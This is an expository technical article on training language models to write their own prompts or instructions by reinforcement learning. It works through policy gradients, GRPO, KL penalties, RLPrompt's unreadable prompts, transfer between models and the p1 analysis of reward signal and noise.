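# Self-prompting: language models that choose their own instructions as a learned action

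## What it means to choose an instruction as an action

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. To produce an answer, a computer draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because this process, called sampling, involves chance, the same model can give different answers to the same question. The text before the answer is the prompt. It usually contains the user's question and some directions for answering it, such as a request to reason step by step or a rule about format.

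Ordinarily an engineer writes a language model's directions once and leaves them in place. In self-prompting, a language model writes them. It first produces a short text, such as a prompt, a plan, a hint or a piece of advice, and then a model produces the answer with that text in its input. We call any such text an instruction. The model that produces the instruction is the writer, and the model that answers under it is the follower. One model can play both roles.

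A few lines of directions can change a model's performance a great deal. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five benchmarks with several fixed templates. It averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and 0.0% with one that describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and asks for the reasoning inside tags. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, were the same throughout. This is an extreme case, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's developers had trained it on questions joined directly to their answers. The Llama and DeepSeek models in the same study answered questions more readily with a template than without one, so the best template for one model can be a poor choice for another.

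Reinforcement learning can find good instructions by trying them and scoring the results. The system takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes actions that earned high rewards more likely. The system's policy is its probability distribution over actions in a given situation. A language model already is a probability distribution over texts, so a text can serve as an action without any added mechanism. In most reinforcement learning on language models, the action is the answer, but in self-prompting it is the instruction, or both the instruction and the answer.

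### Two samples and one reward

Write x for the input, say a word problem in arithmetic, z for the instruction and y for the output. The process then runs as follows:

- The writer samples z from π(z | x).
- The follower samples y from π(y | x, z).
- The output y earns the reward r(x, y).

π stands for a policy in both places, and the vertical bar means "given". For the word problem, the writer might produce "name the unknown and set up an equation before calculating". The follower works through the problem with that sentence in its context. A checking program then compares the final number with the known answer and returns 1 or 0.

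An instruction does not have a reward of its own in this scheme, but it has an expected one, the average over all the outputs the follower might produce under it:

Q(x, z) = Σ π(y | x, z) r(x, y), summed over outputs y.

When the reward is 1 or 0, Q is the follower's success rate on x under z. Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, use exactly this quantity to reward the model that writes their instructions. The writer's objective is the average of Q over the instructions it might produce:

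J = Σ π(z | x) Q(x, z), summed over instructions z.

The instruction's wording affects J only through the follower's outputs. An instruction that leads to good outputs scores well even if no person would recognise it as sensible advice.

### The policy gradient for the writer

Training has to change the writer's weights to increase J. There are too many possible instructions to try them all, and words are discrete, so training can't adjust them by small amounts. The policy gradient avoids both problems by adjusting the writer's probabilities of producing different instructions.

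Suppose that the follower is a frozen model, meaning that its weights stay as they are. Then Q does not depend on the writer's weights, and the gradient of J with respect to those weights (written ∇) is

∇J = Σ Q(x, z) ∇π(z | x).

This sum still runs over every possible text. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and substituting it yields

∇J = Σ π(z | x) Q(x, z) ∇log π(z | x).

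Each term now includes the factor π(z | x), the probability that the writer produces z. The sum is therefore an average over the writer's own samples, and a modest number of samples can estimate it. For each sampled instruction, the follower answers, and training multiplies the reward by ∇log π(z | x) and moves the weights in that direction. One sampled reward can replace Q because its average is Q.

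One refinement appears in nearly every practical version. Since the probabilities of all instructions sum to 1, the average of ∇log π(z | x) is zero, and so one may subtract from the reward any number b that does not depend on the sampled instruction:

∇J = average of (r − b) ∇log π(z | x).

The number b is the baseline, and r − b is the advantage. A good baseline makes the updates vary less without changing their average direction. An instruction becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below it. Williams (1992) introduced this family of rules in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named it REINFORCE, and showed that its updates follow the gradient of expected reward.

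The formula contains no derivative of the follower, so trainers can teach a writer to instruct a model that they can access only by sending text and reading the reply. If training also changes the follower's weights, or if the writer and follower share one set of weights, Q changes too, and the gradient has another term, Σ π(z | x) ∇Q(x, z), which trains the follower to answer.

Suppose the writer chooses between two instructions for one input, and the follower succeeds 70% of the time with instruction A and 30% with B. The writer gives each instruction a score, called a logit, and the difference d between the logits sets the probability of A to p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Expected success is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. The derivative of p with respect to d is p(1 − p), so if d starts at 0 and p at 0.5, the gradient of expected success with respect to d is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. A gradient step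 with step size 5 moves d to 0.5 and p to about 0.62, which raises expected success from 0.50 to about 0.55. A second step with the same step size brings p to about 0.73. Progress slows as p approaches 1 because p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero.

That calculation used the true success rates, but a training run has only the results of individual attempts. With a baseline of 0.5, each attempt in this example gives a gradient estimate of +0.25 if A succeeds or B fails, and −0.25 if A fails or B succeeds. Seventy per cent of attempts push towards A, and thirty per cent push the wrong way, towards B. The estimates average to the correct value of 0.1, but training has to average over many attempts to get close to it. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly this noise can obscure the differences between real prompts.

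### A baseline from a group of instructions

An older method, proximal policy optimization, gets the baseline from an additional network trained to predict the reward, which is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simpler method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops this network and uses the average reward of a group of samples for the same input as the baseline. The samples in that paper were 64 answers to each mathematics question, and for a writer they are instructions.

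Suppose the writer samples four instructions for one input and the follower makes five attempts under each, succeeding once, twice, twice and three times. The rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and their mean is 0.4. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. The update makes the instruction that scored 0.6 more likely and the one that scored 0.2 less likely, and the two average ones contribute nothing. If all four had scored the same, whether 0 or 1, there would be no update.

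GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* defined it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that is about 0.14, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), and the advantages become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The division keeps updates on a common scale across inputs, but rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 would give the same advantages, so a difference that may be pure luck would change the weights as much as a substantial one. Liu and colleagues call the general effect a difficulty bias, because questions that are almost always answered right or almost always answered wrong receive extra weight, and they drop the division. They also object to dividing each sample's contribution by its length, because a writer trained that way would be penalized less for a long bad instruction than for a short one.

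Without the standard deviation, the rule is nearly the textbook policy gradient. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that subtracting the group mean from each score is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to subtracting the average of the other samples. In the example, the best instruction scored 0.6 and the other three averaged 0.33, so its advantage would be 0.27 instead of 0.2. The factor is 4/3 for every instruction in the group, so it only changes the size of the step. Gao and colleagues train their prompt writer with this version of the rule.

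### A fixed prompt as a special case

Conventional prompt engineering fits the same formula. An engineer who tries several texts and keeps one has built a writer that assigns that text probability 1 for every input. Policy gradients cannot improve this writer because the factor p(1 − p) is zero. The alternatives are never sampled, so there is no evidence that one of them might be better. The engineer does any exploration by hand before the prompt goes into use.

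Using one text for every input also limits what the follower can achieve. Take two questions and two instructions. On one question, instruction A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%; on the other, A succeeds 20% of the time and B 80%. If both questions are equally common, A averages 0.5, B averages 0.5, and so does any random mixture that ignores the question. A writer that picks A for the question it suits and B for the other averages 0.8. In general,

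average over x of [max over z of Q(x, z)] ≥ max over z of [average over x of Q(x, z)].

The inequality holds because a writer that chooses an instruction for each input can always use the one that is best on average, so it can do at least as well as that instruction. The two sides are equal when one instruction is best for every input. In that case, a task-level instruction, which is one text for the whole task, does as well as a per-input instruction, which is written anew for each question.

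This result describes the best possible choices, which training may not find. A per-input writer has to recognise from the question which instruction will work best. It also has less evidence for each decision, whereas someone choosing a single prompt can pool the results from every question. But pooling can hide differences between prompts. In the example, A and B have the same average, so comparing averages shows no difference between them, even though the choice matters greatly on each question. Gao and colleagues found a milder form of this on competition mathematics, where different prompts worked better on different questions and the differences partly cancelled out.

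### What randomness is for

When the follower is fixed, J is an average of the values Q(x, z), weighted by the writer's probabilities. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so a writer that always produces the best instruction for each input x does as well as any writer can. It is therefore not obvious why a trained writer should keep sampling.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that training any language model only to maximise expected reward leads it to put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when several texts tie for the highest score, a policy that repeats one of them scores the same as a policy that spreads its probability over all of them, so reward maximisation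 alone favours neither.

Many training methods add a term that changes this. A KL penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple β of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, which is usually the same model before training. Korbak and colleagues give the policy that maximises the combined objective. With Q in the place of the reward, it is

π(z | x) proportional to π₀(z | x) exp(Q(x, z)/β),

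where π₀ is the reference model. In the case of the two instructions with success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and a reference model that chooses each half the time, a β of 0.4 gives A a probability of about 0.73 and a β of 0.1 gives it about 0.98. The writer stays random, to a degree that the designer sets. A bonus for entropy, which rewards spread as such, works in a similar way. In theory a very small KL penalty also settles ties, by keeping the winners in the proportions they had in the reference model. Dymetman argues that real networks, which cannot represent that ideal distribution exactly, tend instead to collapse onto a few outputs as β shrinks.

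Without such a term, the main reason for randomness during training is exploration. A writer that settled early on an instruction with a success rate of 0.5 would never find one with a rate of 0.7. This reason no longer applies once training ends.

Choosing instructions at random can still help afterwards if the follower gets more than one attempt at a problem and the writer cannot tell which instruction suits it. Researchers measure success over several attempts with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the writer cannot distinguish the two questions above, every policy succeeds half the time on a single attempt. Two attempts under the same instruction produce at least one success with probability 0.96 on the question it suits and 0.36 on the other, an average of 0.66. Drawing the instruction at random for each attempt raises the average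 to 0.75, and making one attempt under A and one under B raises it to 0.84. If the writer can distinguish the questions, varying the instruction no longer helps, because two attempts under the right instruction succeed with probability 0.96.

Training on single attempts can reduce this variety. Dymetman cites several studies in which models trained on right-or-wrong rewards improved on the first attempt, but their pass@k for large k fell, sometimes below its level before training.

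### How this differs from chain-of-thought

Many models already write something before they answer. In chain-of-thought, a model reasons in text and then states its conclusion, and the reasoning may well open with a plan. Such a plan looks like an instruction, and the mathematics does not tell them apart. The probability of a plan followed by an answer is

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) π(y | x, z),

which is the two-stage formula again. But the same identity holds wherever one cuts a text in two. If one model produces the whole string and training judges only the outcome, calling the opening lines an instruction changes nothing.

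The practical issue is how to assign credit to each part of an output. GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, which *FIPO* (2026) describes as uniform credit for every step, regardless of what the step contributed. Suppose a model writes a sound plan and then makes an arithmetic mistake. The reward is 0, and if other samples did better, the update makes both the plan and the mistake less likely. On average, sound plans still come out ahead, because they succeed more often than bad ones over many samples. But the signal is noisy, and training never scores the plan separately from the rest of the output.

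A designer can score an instruction by having the follower answer several times under it and averaging the results. If the instruction has a success rate of 0.7, a single right-or-wrong attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.46. Averaging sixteen attempts reduces that to about 0.11 but requires sixteen answers for each instruction. Qu et al. and Gao et al. both define an instruction's reward as this kind of average. Scoring the instruction and the answer separately also lets a designer reward the writer and the follower for different things, which a single score for the whole string does not allow.

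Restricting what the follower sees is another way to separate the two parts. If the follower receives the instruction but not the writer's reasoning, the writer can influence it only through the text of the instruction. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses the extreme case as a game. The writer sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The follower sees only the message and presses a red or a blue button. The reward depends only on the shape and the button, so the pair can earn the full reward whether they use the words with their plain meanings or with the meanings swapped. Which code they learn depends on where training started.

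### Language instructions in earlier reinforcement learning

Researchers had one model give instructions in ordinary language and another carry them out before they applied this split to prompts. In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) built such a pair for a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and attack. An "instructor" model issued orders, such as sending idle peasants to mine, and an "executor" model turned them into moves. Both models learned without rewards, by imitating people from 76,000 pairs of instructions and executions. The best pair won 57.9% and lost 30.5% of its games against an agent that imitated the human moves without using instructions.

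*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced reward as the training signal for choosing instructions. The task was to arrange objects in a physics simulation, with a reward only when every required relation held. A high-level policy chose one sentence from a fixed list of 80, or 240 in a more varied setting, and a low-level policy acted on it for five steps before the next choice. Choosing the sentence was fully a learned action, although the policy learned it through Q-learning, which estimates the value of each sentence and picks the highest, rather than through a policy gradient. Jiang and colleagues trained the low-level policy separately to make each sentence true of the scene, so how it interpreted the sentences did not depend on which ones helped the high-level policy earn reward.

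Jacob and colleagues instead trained the instructor and executor together on wins and losses, starting from models that had imitated people in the 2019 strategy game. The pair's win rate against rule-based opponents rose from 30.3% to 65.7%, but the words in the instructions began to lose their ordinary meaning. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen in that game, so an executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordsmen tends to win more, and training reinforces the mistake. When the retrained executor took orders from the original instructor, which still used words as people do, it won only 48.4% of its games. Sharing one executor among several instructors, each playing under different rules, reduced the drift and raised that figure to 60.7%.

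### Four choices that distinguish the systems

With large language models, the follower can read general English from the start, and the writer can compose any text, whereas Jiang and colleagues' high-level policy chose from a list. Systems that learn their instructions still differ widely, and four design choices account for most of the difference.

The designer has to choose which model writes the instruction and which model follows it. The writer may be a small model used only for this purpose, a large general one, or the follower itself in another role. The choice of follower matters because a hint that helps a capable model may be useless to a weak one. The designer can train the writer, the follower, or both, or can keep every model frozen and search for a good instruction. Instructions may also be task-level or per-input, and the distribution the writer samples from depends on the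 input x only in the per-input case.

With a hand-written system prompt, a person writes one instruction for the whole task, and a model with frozen weights follows it. Gao and colleagues start with two copies of the same model, one to write the instruction and one to follow it, and train only the writer, which also produces one instruction for the whole task. Qu and colleagues train both the writer and the follower, and the writer produces a new instruction for each problem.

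Which model's weights change during training also affects what an instruction means. If the follower is frozen, its response to a given text cannot shift, which rules out the kind of drift that Jacob and colleagues saw in their executor. But the writer can still learn to produce any text that raises the follower's reward, including text that no person would write.

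## RLPrompt: trained prompts that work but cannot be read

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first systems to train a prompt writer by reward. It trained a small network to choose a prompt's tokens one at a time for a frozen model to follow. The resulting prompts beat hand-written ones on average, though many were gibberish. The system is now dated, because the models that followed its prompts, RoBERTa and GPT-2, came from 2019, had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were not trained to follow instructions. But it shows that a writer guided only by reward can learn to produce text no person would write, and researchers were still working out why in 2026.

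### How the writer builds a prompt

Most of the model that writes the prompts is frozen too. Deng and colleagues took distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and inserted a small trainable network just before the layer that produces the token probabilities. Training changes only this network's 3.1 million parameters. For a classification task, the model starts from the placeholder word "classification" and generates a prompt of two or five tokens, a length fixed in advance, with each token conditioned on the ones before it. Its input doesn't include the text to be classified, so it produces one instruction for the whole task.

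The follower in these tasks was RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in blanks. Its input was a film review, then the prompt, then a blank. The review counted as positive if the model gave "great" a higher probability than "terrible" in the blank.

Training uses soft Q-learning instead of a policy gradient. The network learns to estimate the value of each possible next token, and the writer samples tokens with probabilities that rise exponentially with those estimates. The reward comes only after the prompt is complete and the follower has been run on it.

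These rewards were too erratic to learn from directly, partly because some inputs get high rewards under almost any prompt and others get low ones. Deng and colleagues therefore compared prompts on the same input, subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO later did. When they omitted this step in one experiment, training easily collapsed, and they had to rescale the rewards by hand to prevent this. For classification, they also added a bonus for reaching a certain accuracy on each class, and training then found strong prompts more consistently.

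### What the prompts achieved

For classification, RLPrompt used 16 training and 16 validation examples per class. Its five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy over seven sentiment and news datasets, compared with 68.6% for hand-written prompts, 72.2% for worked examples placed in the context, and 69.5% for retraining all of RoBERTa's weights on the same few examples. On four further datasets, retraining did better, averaging 84.1% to RLPrompt's 68.0%. Two of those four have ten or more classes and so supply more training examples.

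The second task was to turn a complaint in a Yelp review sentence into praise, or the reverse, while keeping the rest of the content. The writer learned from a reward for preserving content and achieving the target sentiment, without paired examples. GPT-2-xl, the largest follower, produced the rewrites. The main score multiplies each rewrite's ratings for content, sentiment and grammar, then averages the products on a scale of 0 to 100. Each prompt below has a counterpart for the opposite direction, and the score covers both.

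| Prompt for turning a complaint into praise | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Dutch English excellent Correct (>" | RLPrompt | 62.8 |
| "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive:" (in part) | a person | 62.3 |
| "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" | RLPrompt | 58.9 |
| "Rewrite the sentence to be happier but have the same meaning." | a person | 47.4 |
| "I love my life (" | RLPrompt, restricted to fluent text | 47.4 |
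| No prompt | | 33.6 |

RLPrompt averaged 61.4, against 53.4 for three hand-written prompts and 59.6 for a GPT-2 model whose weights had been trained for the task. But the best hand-written prompt came within half a point of the best learned one, so a prompt did not have to be unreadable to get a top score. Training mainly made scores more consistent, with the three learned prompts scoring between 58.9 and 62.8. The hand-written ones ranged from 47.4 to 62.3, even though all three ask for nearly the same thing.

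### What happened when the prompts had to be fluent

To test whether making prompts more readable reduced performance, Deng and colleagues restricted each prompt token to the 20 most probable next tokens under GPT-2. The prompts' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, fell from about 254,000 to 82, and the style-transfer score fell from 61.4 to about 46.7.

The experiment put fluent prompts at a disadvantage beyond the fluency requirement itself, so it does not show that good prompts have to be unreadable. Twenty choices at each of five positions allow at most 3.2 million prompts, while a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 3 × 10²³. Five tokens also leave little room to describe a task. "I love my life (" is readable, but it sets a mood and does not mention rewriting. The hand-written prompt that scored 62.3 is fluent and describes the task,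 but it is several times longer.

*Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi et al., 2024) later modified the same system and produced prompts that were both more natural than RLPrompt's and more effective. Soft Q-learning includes a reward for entropy, and the paper replaced that reward with a version that removes unlikely tokens from consideration.

Some of the original prompts have a plausible explanation. Words such as "absolutely", "downright" and "profoundly" often appeared in prompts for sentiment. Placed alone before the blank, "Absolutely" gave RoBERTa-large 91.7% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 82.8% for the hand-written "It was", perhaps because "absolutely" usually comes before a strong judgement. Nobody has a comparable explanation for "imentariesariesaryary", which reached 80% accuracy at sorting news stories by topic.

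### Transfer between models, and what it implies

Prompts trained with one follower often worked with another. Deng and colleagues tested this with two-token prompts on film reviews, where guessing is right about half the time. Prompts trained on GPT-2-medium scored 82.1% on that model and 90.5% on RoBERTa-large, almost equal to the 90.7% of RoBERTa-large's own prompts. Prompts transferred less well from large models to small ones. Those trained on GPT-2-large scored 88.1% on that model but 65.5% on distilGPT-2. Transfer from small models to large ones could also be poor, as prompts trained on the smallest RoBERTa scored only 59.8% on GPT-2-large.

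In a later summary, Deng (2023) takes the transfer as a sign that different models have "grasped shared structures for prompting". That may be right, but it is a weaker claim than saying the strings have a shared meaning. For this task, a prompt only has to make the blank a natural place for a verdict that fits the review. Two models trained on similar text can respond alike to a string even if it doesn't stand for anything. If the string had a meaning in the usual sense, its parts should contribute similarly in new combinations, and its effect should carry over to other tasks.

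The combinations behaved erratically. Writing "Absolutely" twice lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy only from 91.7% to 89.2%, but GPT-2-large's dropped from 87.8% to 72.3%.

*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026), a study of newer models, found that prompts transferred poorly to other tasks. The researchers searched for prompts unrelated to the task being tested. A language model proposed personas, rituals and styles of speech, a filter discarded any proposal containing words related to the task, and the highest-scoring prompts became the starting point for the next round. With the model OLMo-3-7B, a prompt found for grade-school arithmetic scored 89.7% on arithmetic, while one found for medical questions scored 14.2% on arithmetic. The arithmetic prompt also did badly on another model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, scoring 37.8% against 53.2% for a prompt found for that model. However,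 when the researchers searched on seven benchmarks at once, they found single prompts that worked on all seven for a given model. The poor transfer between tasks may therefore come from searching on a narrow task.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that unreadable text can convey the same content to different models. Duan and colleagues searched for noisy strings from which two small models could reconstruct an ordinary passage, then gave the strings to five other models and asked them plain questions about the passage. The passages described invented entities, so the models could not answer from memory. Accuracy averaged 80%, compared with 98% for the original passages and 54% for shuffled words with noise mixed in. On easy arithmetic problems, the corresponding figures were 54%, 88% and 27%. The strings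 conveyed facts, which is much more than influencing a choice between two labels. But they also contained many words from the original passage, and the results were much worse when Duan and colleagues excluded those words. This suggests that the models were relying largely on ordinary vocabulary, out of order and surrounded by noise.

### Why the search finds gibberish

A search for the prompt that makes a given answer most probable maximises only P(answer | prompt). Unreadable strings vastly outnumber readable ones, so some of them are likely to score highest. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the objective lacks a prior, P(prompt), the probability of the prompt as ordinary text. Suppose a plain question gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a string of fragments gives it 0.9, so the search prefers the fragments. If a language model assigns the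 question a probability of 10⁻¹² and the fragments 10⁻⁴⁰, multiplying by this prior makes the question score far higher.

A KL penalty can supply the same prior. If the reward is the log-probability of the answer and the penalty's weight β is 1, the optimal policy is proportional to P(prompt) × P(answer | prompt), where P(prompt) is the prompt's probability under the reference model. RLPrompt's standard objective uses the entropy reward from soft Q-learning, which corresponds to a reference model that gives every string of tokens the same probability, so it included no reward for prompts being in English.

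Even with a corrected objective, the search may fail to reach readable prompts. Nando Tezoh and colleagues used a small Llama model to try to recover questions from their answers. A method that started from random tokens and swapped them one by one produced text much less fluent than real questions, even with the prior included. They had more success starting from a fluent guess by a model trained to generate questions from answers. They then proposed random insertions, deletions and replacements, and accepted or rejected each one according to the product of the question's prior probability and the probability of the answer given the question. The resulting questions were the most fluent of any method they compared, and they made the answer only slightly less probable than the real questions did.

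### Why models respond to it

To investigate why gibberish affects a model so strongly, Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time and measured how much the model's internal state changed. Words left over from the original passage had the largest effect, while most of the noise had little. They also found that some of the scrambled keywords returned to their original order in the model's intermediate layers, especially after the model had read a question about them.

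Unreadable prompts can work even without recognisable keywords. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) showed that many ordinary prompts have an unintelligible counterpart that produces similar behaviour, often in other models too. For a small model trained on children's stories, the counterpart of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that the full stop at the end was by far the most influential token in this counterpart. The same was true of the original sentence, so readable prompts can also rely heavily on a few tokens.

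The two kinds of prompt differ in other respects. The unreadable ones use tokens that are rarer in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned these tokens poorly, which would give the search a stronger signal to exploit. A simple classifier could also tell the two kinds apart from a small number of the model's internal activations, even though the outputs were similar.

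Unreadable prompts can also help newer models. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that pruning clear worked examples until they look incoherent can improve performance, sometimes beyond that of leading prompt optimisers. On a set of difficult science questions, Batorski and colleagues got 55.2% from Qwen3.5-27B with prompts made mostly of meaningless characters, against 41.1% with the best of seven standard prompts. Part of this gain may have come from getting the model to finish with an answer that the scoring program could read. The gibberish prompts kept a little English to specify the form of the answer, and under the standard prompts the same model scored between 47% and 83% on grade-school arithmetic, which is low for its size.

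Gibberish prompts were much worse than readable ones at making Qwen3.5-27B always choose the first option. They succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct command and 99.7% for coherent but off-topic prompts.

### From tokens to sentences

By 2024 researchers were using whole pretrained language models to write prompts, since these models can compose ordinary sentences from the start. *PRewrite* (2024) gives a model such as Google's PaLM 2-S a hand-written prompt and asks it for a new version. A separate model, which may be larger and accessible only through an API, answers using the new prompt, and the quality of its answers determines the reward used to train the rewriter. *StablePrompt* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) added an anchor model that adjusts how fast the prompt-writing model may change, so that it can explore new prompts without losing its command of language.

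Another way to keep instructions readable is to let the policy choose only among existing texts. *RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated legal consultations. One language model plays a client who tends to hold back damaging facts unless a question targets them directly, and another plays the lawyer. After a random first choice, a small Q-learning network picks a written questioning strategy for each round, such as inviting the client to talk freely or pressing on gaps in the story. The lawyer model then words the question. The reward is the fraction of the still-missing information, judged against the full record, that the client's reply supplies. Choosing among fixed texts is closer to Jiang and colleagues' list of sentences than to RLPrompt.

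Wang and colleagues also ran RLPrompt on this task, with a newer model writing the prompts and their own reward. Their method scored higher, and RLPrompt's prompts mostly did no better than a single fixed strategy. They attribute this to the knowledge of legal interviewing in the written strategies, which a token-by-token search lacks. However, their score averages how closely each statement obtained matches some fact in the record, so a lawyer model that extracted a few facts accurately could outscore one that uncovered many more with less precision.

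## p1: when rewards can tell a good instruction from a bad one

A writer built on a modern language model produces readable English from the start, but like RLPrompt's writer, it learns only from the follower's scores. Gao and colleagues found that this kind of training improves prompts on some tasks but not on others, even with a lot of computation. They traced this to the rewards, since better prompts reliably score higher on some tasks, while on others random variation in the follower's answers hides the difference. Their method, p1, trains the writer on only the few questions that best separate good prompts from bad ones.

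### Two copies of one model

The writer and the frozen follower are both copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with about 4 billion parameters. The writer produces a system prompt, text that goes before every question in the task. Its only input is a short fixed request for a prompt, without any of the questions. For mathematics, the request includes the sentence "Instruct the model to think and reason like a human."

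At each step the writer samples 16 prompts. In the first experiments, the follower answered every training question once or twice under each prompt, and a program marked the answers right or wrong. Each prompt's reward was the share of answers marked right. Training uses GRPO without a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective keeps the prompts close to what the writer would have written before training.

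### Signal and noise in the reward

Suppose the writer has produced N prompts and the follower answers a single question M times under each. Prompt n has a true success rate pₙ, which nobody observes directly. Its score is the share of the M answers that are right, and this differs from pₙ by a chance error with variance pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M. The scores therefore vary partly because the prompts differ and partly because of these errors. Gao and colleagues show that the expected variance of the scores is the sum of the two effects:

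(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the mean of the true success rates and both sums run over the prompts.

The term before the plus sign is the variance among responses, which is noise for the writer. It reflects how much the follower's results vary under the same prompt, and it shrinks as M grows. The factor (N − 1)/N² is slightly smaller than the 1/N of an ordinary average because the errors also shift the group's mean, which cancels part of them. The term after the plus sign is the variance among system prompts, the spread of their true success rates, which is the writer's signal. It does not contain M, so extra sampling leaves it unchanged.

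If two prompts have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, each lies 0.1 from the mean, so the signal is 0.1² = 0.01. With one answer each, the noise is ¼ × (0.24 + 0.24) = 0.12, twelve times the signal. The better prompt scores higher in only 36% of these comparisons and the worse one in 16%, and the rest are ties. Scores of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.25 and ties have none, so the expected variance is (0.36 + 0.16) × 0.25 = 0.13, the sum of the signal and the noise. With 128 answers each, the noise falls to about 0.001, a tenth of the signal, and the worse prompt scores higher less than once in a thousand comparisons.

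Such noise averages out in the long run, but training has a limited number of steps. If most updates reinforce whichever prompt scored well by chance, the writer's probabilities shift mostly at random and the writer improves little.

The same randomness is useful when training changes the model that answers. The answers are then the actions, and a question that the model gets right half the time produces both successes to reinforce and failures to discourage. Under assumptions about how the gradient relates to the variance in reward among the model's answers, *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected gain from one update on a question is at least proportional to that variance. A question with a success rate near 0.5 under every prompt is therefore good for training a follower, even though it is bad for training a writer.

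### Why training worked on IFBench and stalled on AIME

IFBench tests whether a model obeys strict constraints on its output, such as a required keyword or a limit on capital letters. Gao and colleagues trained the writer on 64 such questions and tested it on 294 others, whose constraints did not appear in training. For mathematics, they trained on the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, and tested on the 2025 questions.

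On IFBench, the training reward rose steadily, and test accuracy rose with it, from 34.7% with a prompt from the start of training to 38.6% with one from step 500. On AIME, the training reward stayed flat, and the corresponding prompts scored 45.2% and 46.2%. GEPA, a search method in which a language model revises prompts after reading about failures, also helped on IFBench but not on AIME, so the difficulty with AIME was not specific to policy gradients.

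To find the cause, Gao and colleagues took 16 prompts from the untrained writer and collected 128 answers to each question under each prompt. On IFBench, the variance among prompts was much larger than the variance among answers, but on AIME it was smaller. This makes sense if a reminder in the prompt can help the follower stay within a word limit, whereas solving a hard mathematics question depends more on whether the follower happens to find the right idea.

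Sampling more answers would reduce the noise, but it is slow. With two answers to each AIME question, collecting the rewards took about 1,400 seconds per training step. At that speed, 128 answers per question would take about a day per step.

Gao and colleagues then trained the writer separately on each of ten AIME questions, with 32 answers per prompt, and averaged three runs per question. The reward improved more on questions with a larger variance among system prompts, and the relationship was roughly linear.

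For a question about a triangle inscribed in a circle, the paper prints one prompt with a reward of 0.31 and another with 0.44. Both consist mainly of long lists of mathematical fields, including elliptic curves and Galois theory, that have little to do with the question, and it is hard to tell from reading them which should work better. Each prompt was scored on 32 answers, so the gap is 10 successes against 14, which chance could easily produce.

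### Adding questions can weaken the signal

Training on all 30 AIME questions together did not help, even though training on some of them individually had worked. Different prompts work best on different questions, so choosing a prompt for each question can beat using one prompt for all of them. Averaging the rewards over all 30 questions hid these differences.

With K questions and M answers to each, the noise falls in proportion to 1/(KM), because each additional answer averages out some of the luck. The signal is now the variance of the prompts' average success rates, and it can fall faster. Suppose the two prompts have success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 on the first question, and 0.45 and 0.55 on a second. Their averages are 0.525 and 0.475. With one answer per question, adding the second question cuts the noise by half, from 0.12 to 0.061, but cuts the signal to a sixteenth, from 0.01 to 0.0006.

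Gao and colleagues calculated the signal and noise for sets of questions of different sizes from AIME and IFBench. The signal fell on both benchmarks as the sets grew. When they kept the number of answers per question fixed, the ratio of signal to noise fell on AIME and stayed level on IFBench. They conclude that IFBench is more homogeneous, meaning that a prompt that works well on one question tends to work well on others.

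Their formula supports a weaker conclusion. With M fixed, the noise falls in proportion to 1/K, so a level ratio means that the signal falls at the same rate. This would happen if a prompt's effects on different questions were unrelated. If good prompts helped equally on every question, the signal would stay constant and the ratio would rise. The falling ratio on AIME implies that prompts that help on one question tend to hurt on others. IFBench is therefore more homogeneous than AIME mainly in that it lacks this tendency, and training works there because single questions already distinguish the prompts well.

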